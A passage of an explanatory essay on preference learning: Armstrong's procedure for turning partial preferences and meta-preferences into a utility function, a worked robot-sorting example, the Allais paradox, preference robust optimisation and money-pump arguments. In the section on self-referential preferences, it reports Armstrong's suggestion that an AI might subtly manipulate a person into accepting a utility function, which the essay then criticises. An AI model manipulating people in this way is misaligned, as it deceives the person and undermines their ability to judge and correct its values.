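The definition does not remove contradictions. In *Toy model piece #1*, a single partial preference forms a cycle, because it holds that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. One reader objected to the sign rule, since a person may want an apple over an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Armstrong replied that the preference depends on circumstances and the rule holds once they are included. The reader answered that if such a condition is easy to miss with fruit, an AI could miss many more important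 ones.

### One-step hypotheticals

At any moment, a person is thinking about very few of their preferences. Someone writing an email has views on politics and music but is not thinking about them. Armstrong therefore defines a person's preferences at a given time to include the judgements they would make if something briefly prompted them, such as a friend's question or an item on television. He calls these prompts one-step hypotheticals.

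Each hypothetical has to be short and the first one in its period, which might be a week. Both rules limit how much the questioning changes the person, because a long enough conversation can persuade people of almost anything. No real interviewer could collect all the answers, since a second question in the same period would break the rule, so an AI would have to estimate what the person would think in response to each one.

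The questions can still be new to the person, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe. Armstrong expects answers to such questions to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday ones, because the wording and timing of a question affect which mental model comes to mind. A reader asked whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both, but that the pattern of contradictions is not random and carries information.

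He gives less weight to judgements about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell, because familiar concepts may not apply there. The person may be completely certain about those judgements, but the designer still gives them less weight out of caution.

### From partial preferences to one utility function

Once the judgements and their strengths are available, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Group similar partial preferences together.
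2. Generalise each group to all possible situations, on the one respect that the group concerns. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere.
3. Combine the groups into one utility function, giving stronger preferences more weight.
4. Use the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, to raise or lower the weights, then combine again.
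5. Use their preferences about the method itself to change how the combining works.

The person's judgements have to be generalised because a utility function could agree with all of them and still be no use for anything they don't cover. Combining conflicting preferences rarely means keeping one and discarding the rest. Armstrong's example is an altruist with murderous urges, who could do charity work and play violent online games.

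The procedure also changes preferences that rest on false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected, the procedure records preferences for happiness and respect instead. The procedure would then steer them away from that person if the belief is wrong.

The fourth step supplies information that the comparison graph lacks. Suppose the person comparing six jobs preferred A to B partly for its prestige, and wishes prestige mattered less to them. In Armstrong's scheme, a meta-preference against some preference reduces its strength by the meta-preference's own strength, down to a minimum of zero. His least-squares formula, with D fixed at 0, then gives:

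| Strength of the wish | A over B becomes | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 2 | A, C, B, D |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2 | B, A, C, D |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | B, C, A, D |

The repair is different if the person preferred C to A only for its shorter commute and thinks commutes should not matter. A meta-preference of strength 1 then removes that comparison, and the others fit exactly, with A at 10, B at 4 and C at 2. The same five answers can therefore lead to either order, depending on what the person thinks of their own reasons.

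### The robot that sorts cubes and eggs

Armstrong worked through these steps by hand in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The red cubes, which he calls rubes, and the blue eggs, which he calls bleggs, each have their own bin. The robot's judgements have these average strengths:

| Judgement | Cubes | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
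| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over belt | 2 | None |
| Each place on the belt over the next one along | 1 | 1 |

The preferences contain no cycle, but their strengths conflict. For cubes, the two comparisons with the floor imply a gap of 24 between the bins, while the robot's stated gap is 20. For eggs, the implied gap is 18 and the stated gap is 17.

With the floor at 0, symmetry puts the right bin at some value *x* and the wrong bin at −*x*. Let *s* be the stated gap between the bins and *t* the gap between either bin and the floor. Armstrong's formula then minimises

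s(s − 2x)² + 2t(t − x)²,

which gives x = (s² + t²)/(2s + t). For cubes this is 544/52, or 10.46, and for eggs it is 8.60. Both lie between what the bin comparison implies (10 and 8.5) and what the floor comparisons imply (12 and 9).

The belt has separate values, including the strange ones for eggs that the equal-average rule produced. A cube that leaves the room on the belt lowers the utility by 4.44.

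The robot then applies two meta-preferences. One, of strength 1, is to treat cubes and eggs symmetrically. Each of the three judgements about bins is 3 stronger for cubes than for eggs, so the cube strength falls by 1 and the egg strength rises by 1, leaving a difference of 1. The bin strengths become 19, 11 and 11 for cubes and 18, 10 and 10 for eggs. A meta-preference of strength 1.5 would have removed the difference and given both objects a value of 9.53.

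The other, of strength 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It reduces the two belt preferences, of strengths 2 and 1, to zero, so all the belt values disappear. This removes the odd values for eggs, but it doesn't supply the missing comparison, and it removes the sensible values too. The robot's only penalty for letting a cube roll out of the room is now losing the chance to put it in a bin.

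Subtracting a fixed amount in this way affects weak preferences most. A meta-preference of strength 2 removes a tenth of a preference of strength 20 and all of a preference of strength 2, even if the person thinks equally badly of both. Reducing each strength by the same percentage would treat them alike. The robot's meta-preferences do not determine which rule it would want.

| Stage | Cube in the right bin | Egg in the right bin |
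|---|---|---|
| First combination | 10.46 | 8.60 |
| After the two meta-preferences | 9.84 | 9.22 |
| After also penalising uncertainty | 9.00 | 8.40 |

The last row applies the robot's preference about the method. The robot's answers vary with the wording of the question, and it wants to reduce each strength by the standard deviation of those answers. The results correspond to standard deviations of 1 for the comparison between bins and 2 for each comparison with the floor.

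How much this rule changes the outcome depends on its weight, *w*, and the default method's weight, *d*. If the final function is a weighted average and *w* equals *d*, its values are 9.42 and 8.81, halfway between the last two rows. If *d* is nine times *w*, they are 9.75 and 9.14. The robot has a view about *w* but not about *d*, so the designer has to choose *d*.

The model is a worked calculation, not a test of the method. Armstrong says he could not find a suitable agent in the machine learning literature, so he wrote the preferences himself. He also assumed that a learning algorithm would recognise different wordings as the same question and ignore trivial differences between floor tiles.

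### Preferences about who one is

Some preferences concern the person's own identity, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself rather than just wanting somebody to understand them. Armstrong thinks a sum handles such preferences badly, because a large gain on one could outweigh the complete loss of another. He proposes combining them with a smoothed minimum, which stays close to the lowest value and so protects the least satisfied preference.

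His example adds a second robot. Let U be the value of what our robot has sorted, and U′ the value of what the other has sorted. Asked at the start, our robot counts both equally and would choose U + U′. During the work, it turns out to care mostly about its own contribution until it has caught up. The strict version of this is

min(2U, U + U′).

If U is smaller than U′, then 2U is the smaller term and only our robot's own work counts. Once U is at least as large, both robots' work counts equally. The smoothed version, with V₁ = 2U and V₂ = U + U′, is

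−(1/λ) ln(e^(−λV₁) + e^(−λV₂)),

where a larger λ makes it closer to the strict minimum. With λ = 0.1, the value of one further unit of work is:

| U | U′ | Done by our robot | Done by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 20 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

The robot's first answer was honest but mistaken about what it would later want. If it has a meta-preference for using its future judgements, the procedure adopts the smoothed minimum, even though the robot expected the plain sum.

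A minimum also requires more information than a sum. Adding 4 to one utility everywhere never changes which option has the largest sum, but it can change which has the largest minimum. Suppose one life scores 10 for honesty and 2 for success, and another scores 5 for each. The second has the higher minimum. If every success score rises by 4, the minimums become 6 and 5, and the first life has the higher one. Comparisons between options determine only the differences between scores, not where zero lies on each scale. Armstrong suggests setting zero at what the person regards as the status quo. He is less sure what should happen when someone disowns part of their identity, and doubts that its weight should simply fall to zero.

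### Preferences that refer to themselves

The procedure requires meta-preferences to be ordered so that each refers only to those below it. Otherwise, a meta-preference can act on itself. For example, "I want my moral system to be simple" is itself a simple preference, so it could increase its own weight.

Suppose a meta-preference of strength 4 subtracts its current weight from every simple preference, and it is simple too, so it also applies to itself. It reduces its own weight to 0, where it has no effect, so its weight returns to 4. The only stable weight is 2, the solution to w = 4 − w. If it adds its weight instead, the equation w = 4 + w has no solution, and the weight grows without limit. Armstrong's ordering rule excludes both cases, and he leaves contradictory self-reference as an unsolved problem.

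One such preference is common. People often reject values because someone else has imposed them, so they may refuse any utility function that an AI presents as what they really want. Armstrong suggests involving the person in building it or, if the function is known to be fairly safe, having the AI subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more, and asked why the AI should not just let them change their minds. This objection seems right, since a procedure justified by a person's own judgements is no longer justified in that way if it alters them.

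### Whether meta-preferences deserve this authority

Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment and philosophy, objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. People's meta-preferences would also lead them to different final values, which cannot all be right if there are moral facts. Armstrong replied that in the bad cases he would give more weight to ordinary preferences than to meta-preferences, and that he was working on the case of people who are ignorant but confident. But someone has to decide who these people are, and they would not agree that the description fits them, so the designer's judgement replaces theirs.

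Dai was less worried about someone like the moral philosopher William MacAskill, but he argued that MacAskill would want to work out his values by doing philosophy, so extracting his meta-preferences would require an AI that can do philosophy. Armstrong answered that an AI could simulate MacAskill until he settled on a method. Armstrong expected his own procedure to give a less satisfying result, which MacAskill would find understandable but somewhat ad hoc. He was aiming for an adequate result because he doubted that an optimal one exists.

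They also disagree about what happens if the result is wrong. Dai imagines that total hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the best world has the most pleasure minus pain, is true. A powerful AI that followed people's combined preferences might then devote only a small part of the universe's resources to what matters, and nobody could correct the mistake once the AI was acting on a fixed function. Dai would therefore prefer not to settle values until people understand how to do philosophy reliably, and hopes that countries and companies can coordinate to allow time for this. Armstrong finds moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, increasingly incoherent, but says he would defer to compelling reasons for a particular theory. He adds that people could learn of those reasons and change their preferences before the procedure runs, though this helps only if someone discovers the reasons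 in time.

The function filters out factual mistakes, but Armstrong accepts that it keeps a person's moral faults, so a selfish person gets a selfish function. He would combine different people's functions at a later stage and remove preferences for harming others then.

Charlie Steiner raises a different concern in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He is sympathetic to the aim but compares his view to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human insight. On that view, hand-made categories such as identity preferences and levels of meta-preference are the part most likely to fail. Armstrong, however, tried to build in only the distinctions he thought crucial and leave the rest for the system to learn. Mindermann and Armstrong's result also limits Steiner's comparison,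 because no amount of computation can extract an assumption that the behaviour does not contain.

The categories can also be hard to apply. When Armstrong tried the method on his own ranking of the Star Wars films, he was unsure whether some of his meta-preferences were genuine. One had been largely subconscious, and another looked more like an ordinary preference. He concluded that if the category is unclear, that part of the procedure needs more work.

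### When the person's concepts no longer fit

Armstrong originally thought that standard machine learning could already generalise partial preferences. Dai gave a counterexample: he values positive conscious experience, but cannot tell which physical systems have any, so he cannot extend the preference to every possible world. He saw this as a hard philosophical problem and doubted that standard methods could solve it. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not do this yet, but placed the difficulty in a different step of the procedure, connecting mental symbols to the world, which makes the problem no easier.

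The robot faces a small version of this problem when purple cubes and eggs arrive. It could ignore them, treat a purple cube as a fraction of a red one, or put purple objects in the two spare bins between the red and blue ones. All three rules fit its existing preferences. A purple icosahedron is even harder to sort, because its colour is halfway between red and blue and its shape is somewhere between an egg and a cube. If the robot associates cubes more with sharp edges than with flat sides or size, it will put the icosahedron nearer the cubes, but a robot with other associations might not.

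Then objects arrive that resemble neither cubes nor eggs, some of them alive or glowing, along with a button that stops them coming. A robot that cares only about bins can ignore the objects, so it has no reason to press the button. If it had kept its belt preferences, it would have to decide whether each object was partly a cube whose loss would matter. For an object that counts as half a cube and half an egg, a cautious robot might give up as much as 3.22 to avoid having to decide. The bins-only meta-preference therefore removed a source of caution along with the odd values.

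Armstrong's later work, which he calls concept extrapolation, concentrates on this step. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he discusses the researcher Nate Soares's worry that an AI's abilities will at some point generalise much more easily than its goals. Armstrong treats a gain in ability as partly a change in the AI's model of the world. He expects things to go badly wrong if the model changes while the goals keep their old definitions, so he thinks the goals need to change with the model. The robot, for example, would have to work out what "cube" should mean each time it learns of a new kind of object.

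## Preferences over gambles

Least squares and Armstrong's formula both require people to state how strong their preferences are, which many people find hard. Choices between gambles reveal the sizes of the gaps in utility without anyone having to give a number.

Suppose a person likes job A best and job D least, and an interviewer offers them a choice between job B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and D otherwise. They will probably take the gamble if *p* is close to 1 and take B if it is close to 0, and at some value in between they will not mind which they get. If that value is 40%, B lies 40% of the way up from D to A on the utility scale. Dropping the preference for C over A gave the same result, with A at 10, B at 4 and D at 0.

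The two methods can also give different results. Someone who dislikes risk might want a 70% chance of A, and otherwise D, before giving up a certain B. Based on this gamble, the gap between A and B is 30% of the distance from D to A, but based on the person's stated strengths, it is 60%.

### The axioms and the theorem

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people value a lottery by its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later worked out which preferences fit this rule. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* lists their four axioms, of which completeness and transitivity are already familiar and now apply to lotteries. The other two are new:

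- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Someone who would not risk their life for a better job at any odds violates this axiom.
- Independence: L ≽ M holds exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every probability *p* above 0. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails", because the two gambles differ only if the coin lands heads.

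By the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that L ≽ M if and only if L's expected utility is at least as high as M's. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

A proof sketch for finitely many outcomes starts with the best outcome, *b*, and the worst, *w*. By continuity, each outcome *x* is exactly as good as some gamble between *b* and *w*, and we let u(x) be the chance of *b* in that gamble. By independence, we can replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. The lottery then becomes a single gamble between *b* and *w*, whose chance of *b* is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Independence also implies that a higher chance of *b* is better, so the person ranks lotteries by expected utility.

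### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make in a way that no expected-utility function fits. The prizes are in millions of francs. It helps to imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| L | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| M | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 500 | 0 |

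Many people choose K, which makes them rich for certain, over L. Many of the same people choose N over M, since a 10% chance of 500 million seems better than an 11% chance of 100 million.

K and L pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do M and N. On the other eleven tickets, K is identical to M, and L to N. By independence, the last 89 tickets should not affect either choice, so anyone who prefers K to L should prefer M to N.

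The same conflict appears in the utilities. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning 100 million a utility of *v*, and winning 500 million a utility of 1.

- K over L requires v > 0.1 + 0.89v, so *v* must be above 10/11, or about 0.909.
- N over M requires 0.1 > 0.11v, so *v* must be below 10/11.

The comparison graph does not show this conflict. Its only arrows, from K to L and from N to M, are in separate linked classes. It has no cycle and no redundant equation, and six strict orderings of the four lotteries satisfy both answers, so the earlier tests classify the data as only underconstrained. Those tests treat each option's utility as independent, but under expected utility the values of all four lotteries depend on the single number *v*. The utility difference between K and L must equal the difference between M and N, since both are 0.11v − 0.1. Given the preference for K over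 L, independence therefore implies an arrow from M to N, which contradicts the person's preference for N over M.

As with the adviser's meeting places, we can remove the contradiction by describing the options more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 million may feel worse than winning nothing when no sure prize was available. If *v* is 0.9 and this disappointment lowers the utility of "nothing" in L from 0 to −0.2, K is worth 0.9 and L is worth 0.899, so both common answers fit. But an analyst who may add a new outcome whenever a conflict appears can make any answers fit, so the axiom no longer rules anything out.

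### How often people choose this way

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalyses 81 experiments from 29 studies and calls the Allais pattern "fragile". A manuscript version lists results for 83 experiments with 9,152 pairs of answers. The two extra experiments may be two Ugandan samples that it includes twice with identical results. When the manuscript's figures are pooled, about 62% of the pairs fit expected utility, 23% show the Allais pattern, and 15% show the reverse (L preferred to K, and M to N).

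The design of the experiment changes these shares greatly:

| Design | People | Fit expected utility | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais's prizes in dollars, not paid out | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| The same prizes, with each lottery described in three steps | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Hypothetical prizes of up to about $28, students in a laboratory | 79 | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0% |
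| Real prizes of up to about $23, with similar chances of the top prize and of nothing | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

The Allais pattern is most likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter presents each lottery as a plain list of probabilities. The reverse pattern is most likely when the riskier lottery splits the shifted probability evenly between the top prize and nothing, rather than ten to one as Allais did. The Allais pattern is significantly more common than its reverse in 38 of the 83 experiments and significantly less common in 17, using a one-sided 5% test. The difference is not significant in the other 28.

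This is weaker support for expected utility than it may appear. Someone who flipped a coin for both choices would fit the theory half the time, so 62% is only modestly better. The reverse pattern violates independence just as the Allais pattern does, so if 56% of a group choose it, their answers need repair as much as those of people who show the Allais pattern. Blavatskyy and colleagues make a good case that the direction of the violation depends on the design, but expected utility predicts no violation in either direction, so this does little to support it.

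Another well-known violation of independence is the common-ratio effect. Someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a somewhat larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so the two choices contradict each other under expected utility. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reviewed 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the effect also depends systematically on the design of the experiment.

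### Repairing preferences over gambles

niplav tried two ways of representing inconsistent preferences over lotteries. One is a weighted graph, meaning a comparison graph of the outcomes with a strength on each arrow, which Hodge decomposition can repair quickly.

A weighted graph, however, cannot represent the Allais answers. Its points are the three prizes, and the strengths between them must imply a single value of *v*, which cannot be both above and below 10/11. The same problem arises with only two outcomes, a holiday and no holiday. Suppose someone prefers a 60% chance of the holiday to a 50% chance, but an 80% chance to a 90% chance. The arrow between the two outcomes would have to point both ways. Drawing both arrows would record the conflict, but not which gambles the person preferred. An analyst using a weighted graph must therefore resolve the conflict while entering the data,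 before the repair begins.

niplav's other representation is an arbitrary relation over lotteries, which can record any pattern of preferences at all. But even two outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, one for each probability, and most relations over them have no finite description. niplav could not find an algorithm for repairing them.

A finite list of answers is easier to repair, and analysts can do so in several ways. They can look for the utility function that violates the recorded preferences by the smallest total margin. For the Allais answers, that gives *v* = 10/11, which makes K and L equally good and M and N equally good. As with a cycle of equal strengths, the closest fit turns two definite preferences into ties. Analysts can also discard one answer, but the two answers don't show which one to discard.

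Another response is to change the theory of choice. In cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, people can weight probabilities unevenly and judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Suppose someone treats a 10% chance as 0.19, an 11% chance as 0.20 and a 99% chance as 0.91, and that *v* is 0.8. Then K is worth 0.8 and L is worth 0.19 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 0.8 = 0.77, while M is worth 0.16 and N is worth 0.19. This person would therefore make both common choices, K over L and N over M.

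Another repair, then, is to keep *v* at 0.8 and replace the uneven weights with the true probabilities. L is then worth 0.812, so the person's choice changes from K to L, while N still beats M. The repair is justified only if the uneven weights are a mistake and not part of what the person wants. Mindermann and Armstrong's result implies that we cannot tell which from the choices alone.

### What a few answers leave open

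Preferences over gambles can also leave a utility function underconstrained, because each preference gives one linear inequality in the utilities, and a few inequalities usually leave a range of possible functions.

Take jobs A, B and D, with u(A) = 1, u(D) = 0 and u(B) = *v*. If the interviewer knows only that A is better than B and B better than D, *v* can be anything between 0 and 1. Now the person gives two answers:

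1. They prefer B for certain to a 30% chance of A (and D otherwise), so v > 0.3.
2. They prefer a 60% chance of A to B for certain, so v < 0.6.

Any *v* between 0.3 and 0.6 fits. An interviewer who always asks about the middle of the remaining range halves it with each answer, so five more answers would narrow it to less than 0.01. With a fourth job, C, there are two unknown utilities, and each answer cuts the region of possible pairs along a straight line. For example, if someone prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or D, then u(B) + u(C) > 1.

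*A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) uses the case where only the order is known to show that incomplete preferences can violate the usual continuity axiom even though every candidate satisfies it. This axiom, the Archimedean condition, requires that a gamble between A and D be better than B if its chance of D is small enough. But for any chance of A below 100%, some candidate puts *v* higher than that chance and ranks B above the gamble. So if the person prefers one lottery to another only when all the candidates agree, no such gamble beats B. The paper replaces the axiom with a condition on sequences of lotteries and proves that a set of utilities can represent preferences that satisfy its axioms.

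An observer may not be able to find a person's utility function even if it is unique. The theorem guarantees uniqueness given the person's preferences over all lotteries, but an interviewer has only finitely many answers. Chambers and colleagues point out that a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger sets of answers without approaching the one that produced them. They prove that recovery is possible for many models when the outcomes are amounts of money and the person always prefers more, but jobs have no such obvious ordering.

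### Choosing for the worst candidate

Preference robust optimisation is a method for making a decision before the range has closed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to the economist Fabio Maccheroni and credit Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage with its formal development. The analyst collects every utility function that fits the answers into what they call an ambiguity set, U, and solves

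max over decisions *z* of the min over *u* in U of the expected utility of *z* under *u*.

For each decision, we find the lowest expected utility that any candidate utility function gives it, then choose the decision whose lowest value is highest. Armbruster and Delage showed that under mild conditions a computer can solve this problem as a linear program, a standard kind of calculation that runs quickly.

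Suppose the person can choose between B for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D. B could be worth as little as 0.3 and the gamble is worth exactly 0.4, so the method picks the gamble. Yet B is better for every *v* between 0.4 and 0.6, which is two-thirds of the remaining range. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) describes this as a main concern about the method, since a large ambiguity set can make the decision too cautious. The usual remedy is to choose questions that shrink the set quickly. For example, if the person prefers B to a gamble with a 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of D, then *v* is at least 0.45 and the method picks B.

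The choice also depends on how the analyst scales the candidates. Wu and colleagues follow the usual practice and set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. We could equally set u(D) = 0 and u(B) = 1, which changes none of the candidates' preferences. A's utility then lies between 1.67 and 3.33, so the gamble is worth as little as 0.67 while B is always worth 1, and the method picks B. Because a utility function's unit is arbitrary, comparing the lowest values across functions requires a common scale, which cannot be determined from the person's answers.

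### Allowing for inconsistent answers

The method does not work when contradictory answers leave no candidates. Suppose the person's third answer is that a 25% chance of A is better than B, so *v* should be below 0.25. They have already said that B is better than a 30% chance of A, which requires *v* to be above 0.3. The comparison graph again has no cycle, and the answers conflict only because a 30% chance of A must be better than a 25% chance.

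Wu and colleagues assume that the answers are consistent when they define the ambiguity set, and refer readers to earlier work, including Armbruster and Delage's, for ways to handle contradictions. An analyst can limit how many answers a candidate utility function may contradict, or limit the total amount by which it may violate the inequalities.

| Rule | Values of *v* that remain |
|---|---|
| No errors allowed | None |
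| At most one wrong answer | Below 0.25, or between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Total error of at most 0.05 | Between 0.25 and 0.3 |
| Total error of at most 0.1 | Between 0.2 and 0.35 |

Allowing one wrong answer, which corresponds to discarding comparisons, excludes the values between 0.25 and 0.3 because they contradict two answers. Allowing a total error of 0.05, which corresponds to fitting the closest utility function, leaves only those values because they miss both answers by a little. The analyst has to choose the rule and the cap, and here the two rules give nearly opposite results.

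*Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) treats the person's utility function as random. If *v* is 0.2 on some days and 0.5 on others, all three answers can be true when the person gives them. The analyst estimates a set of probability distributions over utility functions and chooses the option that does best under its worst distribution in the set. This suits someone whose tastes change, like the adviser, but estimating a distribution takes many more answers than estimating a single number.

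None of these rules helps if people systematically depart from expected utility. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) simulated a person who follows cumulative prospect theory, then fitted expected utility to their answers. From 40 answers on, the ambiguity set no longer contained the person's true value function. It still contained other functions, so an empty set would not have alerted the analyst to the problem. With 50 answers, the method overestimated how much money the person would need to make a risky loss acceptable. A model that also estimated the uneven probability weights came closer to the true amount. More answers can therefore make an analyst more confident in the wrong utility function, but one simulated person whose answers followed cumulative prospect theory exactly does not show how well the second model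 would do with real people.

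## Whether inconsistent preferences should be turned into one utility function

An analyst can always fit some utility function to a person's answers, but people disagree about whether this is a good idea. Those who favour repairing inconsistent preferences say that someone with cyclic preferences can lose money by acting on them, that utility functions remain stable when an agent can rewrite its own goals, and that one agent can easily pass a utility function to another. Critics dispute all three claims, and some think that even a careful repair would misrepresent the person.

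### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that a person willingly accepts but that leaves them where they started with less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 whose dean can offer three contracts. The academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, because each step up in prestige lowers the salary by only $500. But they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

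The person comparing six jobs could lose more. Suppose they hold job A and each point of strength is worth $100 to them.

| Swap | Stated gap | Most they would pay | Trader's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | 1 | $100 | $50 |
| C for B | 2 | $200 | $150 |
| B for A | 6 | $600 | $500 |

They end up with A again, but have lost $700. A greedier trader could take almost $900 per round, because the strengths around the cycle add up to 9. With a utility function, the differences in utility around any loop add up to zero, so nobody can take money this way from a person who acts on repaired preferences. This is true of every repair, whichever of A, B and C it ranks first, so the argument doesn't help us choose between repairs.

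Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that a person who sees where the trades lead can refuse. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, work through this reply using backward induction, which means predicting the last choice and reasoning back to the first. If the person ever holds B, they will pay to return to A. Swapping C for B therefore means ending up with A and $700 less, and they would rather keep C. So they pay $50 to swap A for C and stop there, with a job they prefer to the one they started with.

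Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then describe a pump that works on people who reason this way. The person again holds A, and the trader makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the person accepts one:

1. Pay $500 to keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

Someone who refuses all three offers keeps A without paying. But the person in the example would accept C if they reached the last offer, so when offered B, they are choosing between B and C and would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A minus $500. They prefer A to B by $600, so they pay $500 for the job they already had. If one-cent differences don't change their preferences, a longer series of such offers can cost them more than a million dollars.

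Rabinowicz's earlier pump of this kind repeated any offer the person refused. It relies on people still trusting their own judgement after making an irrational choice, which is doubtful. The newer pump doesn't rely on this, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading.

The money-pump argument assumes that the person judges each choice only by what they can still get, a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Someone who decides at the start to refuse every offer, and sticks to it, keeps A without paying anything, but has to turn down C at the end even though they prefer it to A. In *Money pump with foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) accepts that a resolute person cannot lose money in a money pump, but argues that rationality applies to actions one at a time and so does not require resolve. Rabinowicz also questions whether being exploitable proves that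 someone is irrational.

The person could also say that paying for A when they could have kept it for free is a worse outcome than just having A and less money. Gustafsson replies that this assumes a person may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like. The idea that disappointment might explain the Allais choices has the same problem.

Traders like these may also be rare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites an argument by Laibson and Yariv that competitive markets eliminate them. If one trader charges $700 for a round of swaps, another can offer the same swaps for less.

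### Whether an inconsistent person has reason to change

Katja Grace asks whether someone who loses money in this way has any reason, by their own standards, to become consistent. In the example she discusses, a person prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They pay a penny to swap mushrooms for pineapple, then accept onions, then accept mushrooms again. Losing a penny for nothing looks bad, but the person also sees each swap as an improvement, so why should they reform because of the lost penny and ignore the improvements?

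She adds that a small inconsistency can spread. Suppose someone with four apples considers an apple worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. They sell two apples for $1 each and buy one back for $2. They consider each trade even, but they now have three apples. By repeating or reversing these trades, they can make almost any number of apples as good as any other. They can then say that becoming more consistent would be an improvement, but they can say the same about becoming less consistent.

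The money-pump argument relies on one more comparison in the graph, "A is better than A minus $700", which contradicts what the three swaps imply. The argument works only on people who trust that comparison more than their comparisons between jobs. Most people probably do, which gives them a reason to change, but the reason depends on what they happen to care about. Grace thinks people tend to become more consistent over time, and would like an explanation for this that might also apply to an AI with an unfamiliar mind.

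### Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

Gustafsson also uses money pumps to argue that preferences must be complete. The person who swaps A with a raise for E, and then E for A without the raise, has been money-pumped. But their preferences did not require either swap, because they had no preference between E and either version of A.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this into a formal reply. It starts from Suzumura consistency, a condition that forbids any chain of "at least as good" judgements from returning to its start if the chain contains a strict preference. Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) argues that rationality requires Suzumura consistency, but neither completeness nor transitivity.

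The answers about the six jobs fail the condition because they contain a cycle. Without the preference for C over A, they meet the condition but are still not transitive, because the person preferred A to B and B to C but never compared A with C. Any preferences that meet the condition can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking, so the condition allows missing comparisons but not contradictions.

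Petersen proves that when people meet this condition and know what each choice leads to, no pump can force them to accept a sure loss, even if they never look ahead. They might still end up with one, as in the swap through E. To prevent this, Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the person finds the acceptable plans among those still open to them and rejects any that is worse than a plan they could have chosen earlier.

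In the example, the person can keep A with the raise, take E and stay there, or take E and then move to A without the raise. The last plan is worse than the first, so the rule excludes it. The other two remain open because the person has not ranked them. Petersen proves that this rule avoids every sure loss for people who plan ahead, including when outcomes are uncertain.

After moving to E, the person must refuse A because of an option that is no longer available, so Petersen's rule violates Decision-Tree Separability. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al.) takes this as a reason to doubt the principle, but someone who finds the principle obvious could reject the rule instead. People with cyclic preferences could protect themselves with a similar policy, such as never making the trade that completes a money pump. But that policy would sometimes require them to choose the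 option they like less, whereas Petersen's rule only decides between options that the person hasn't ranked.

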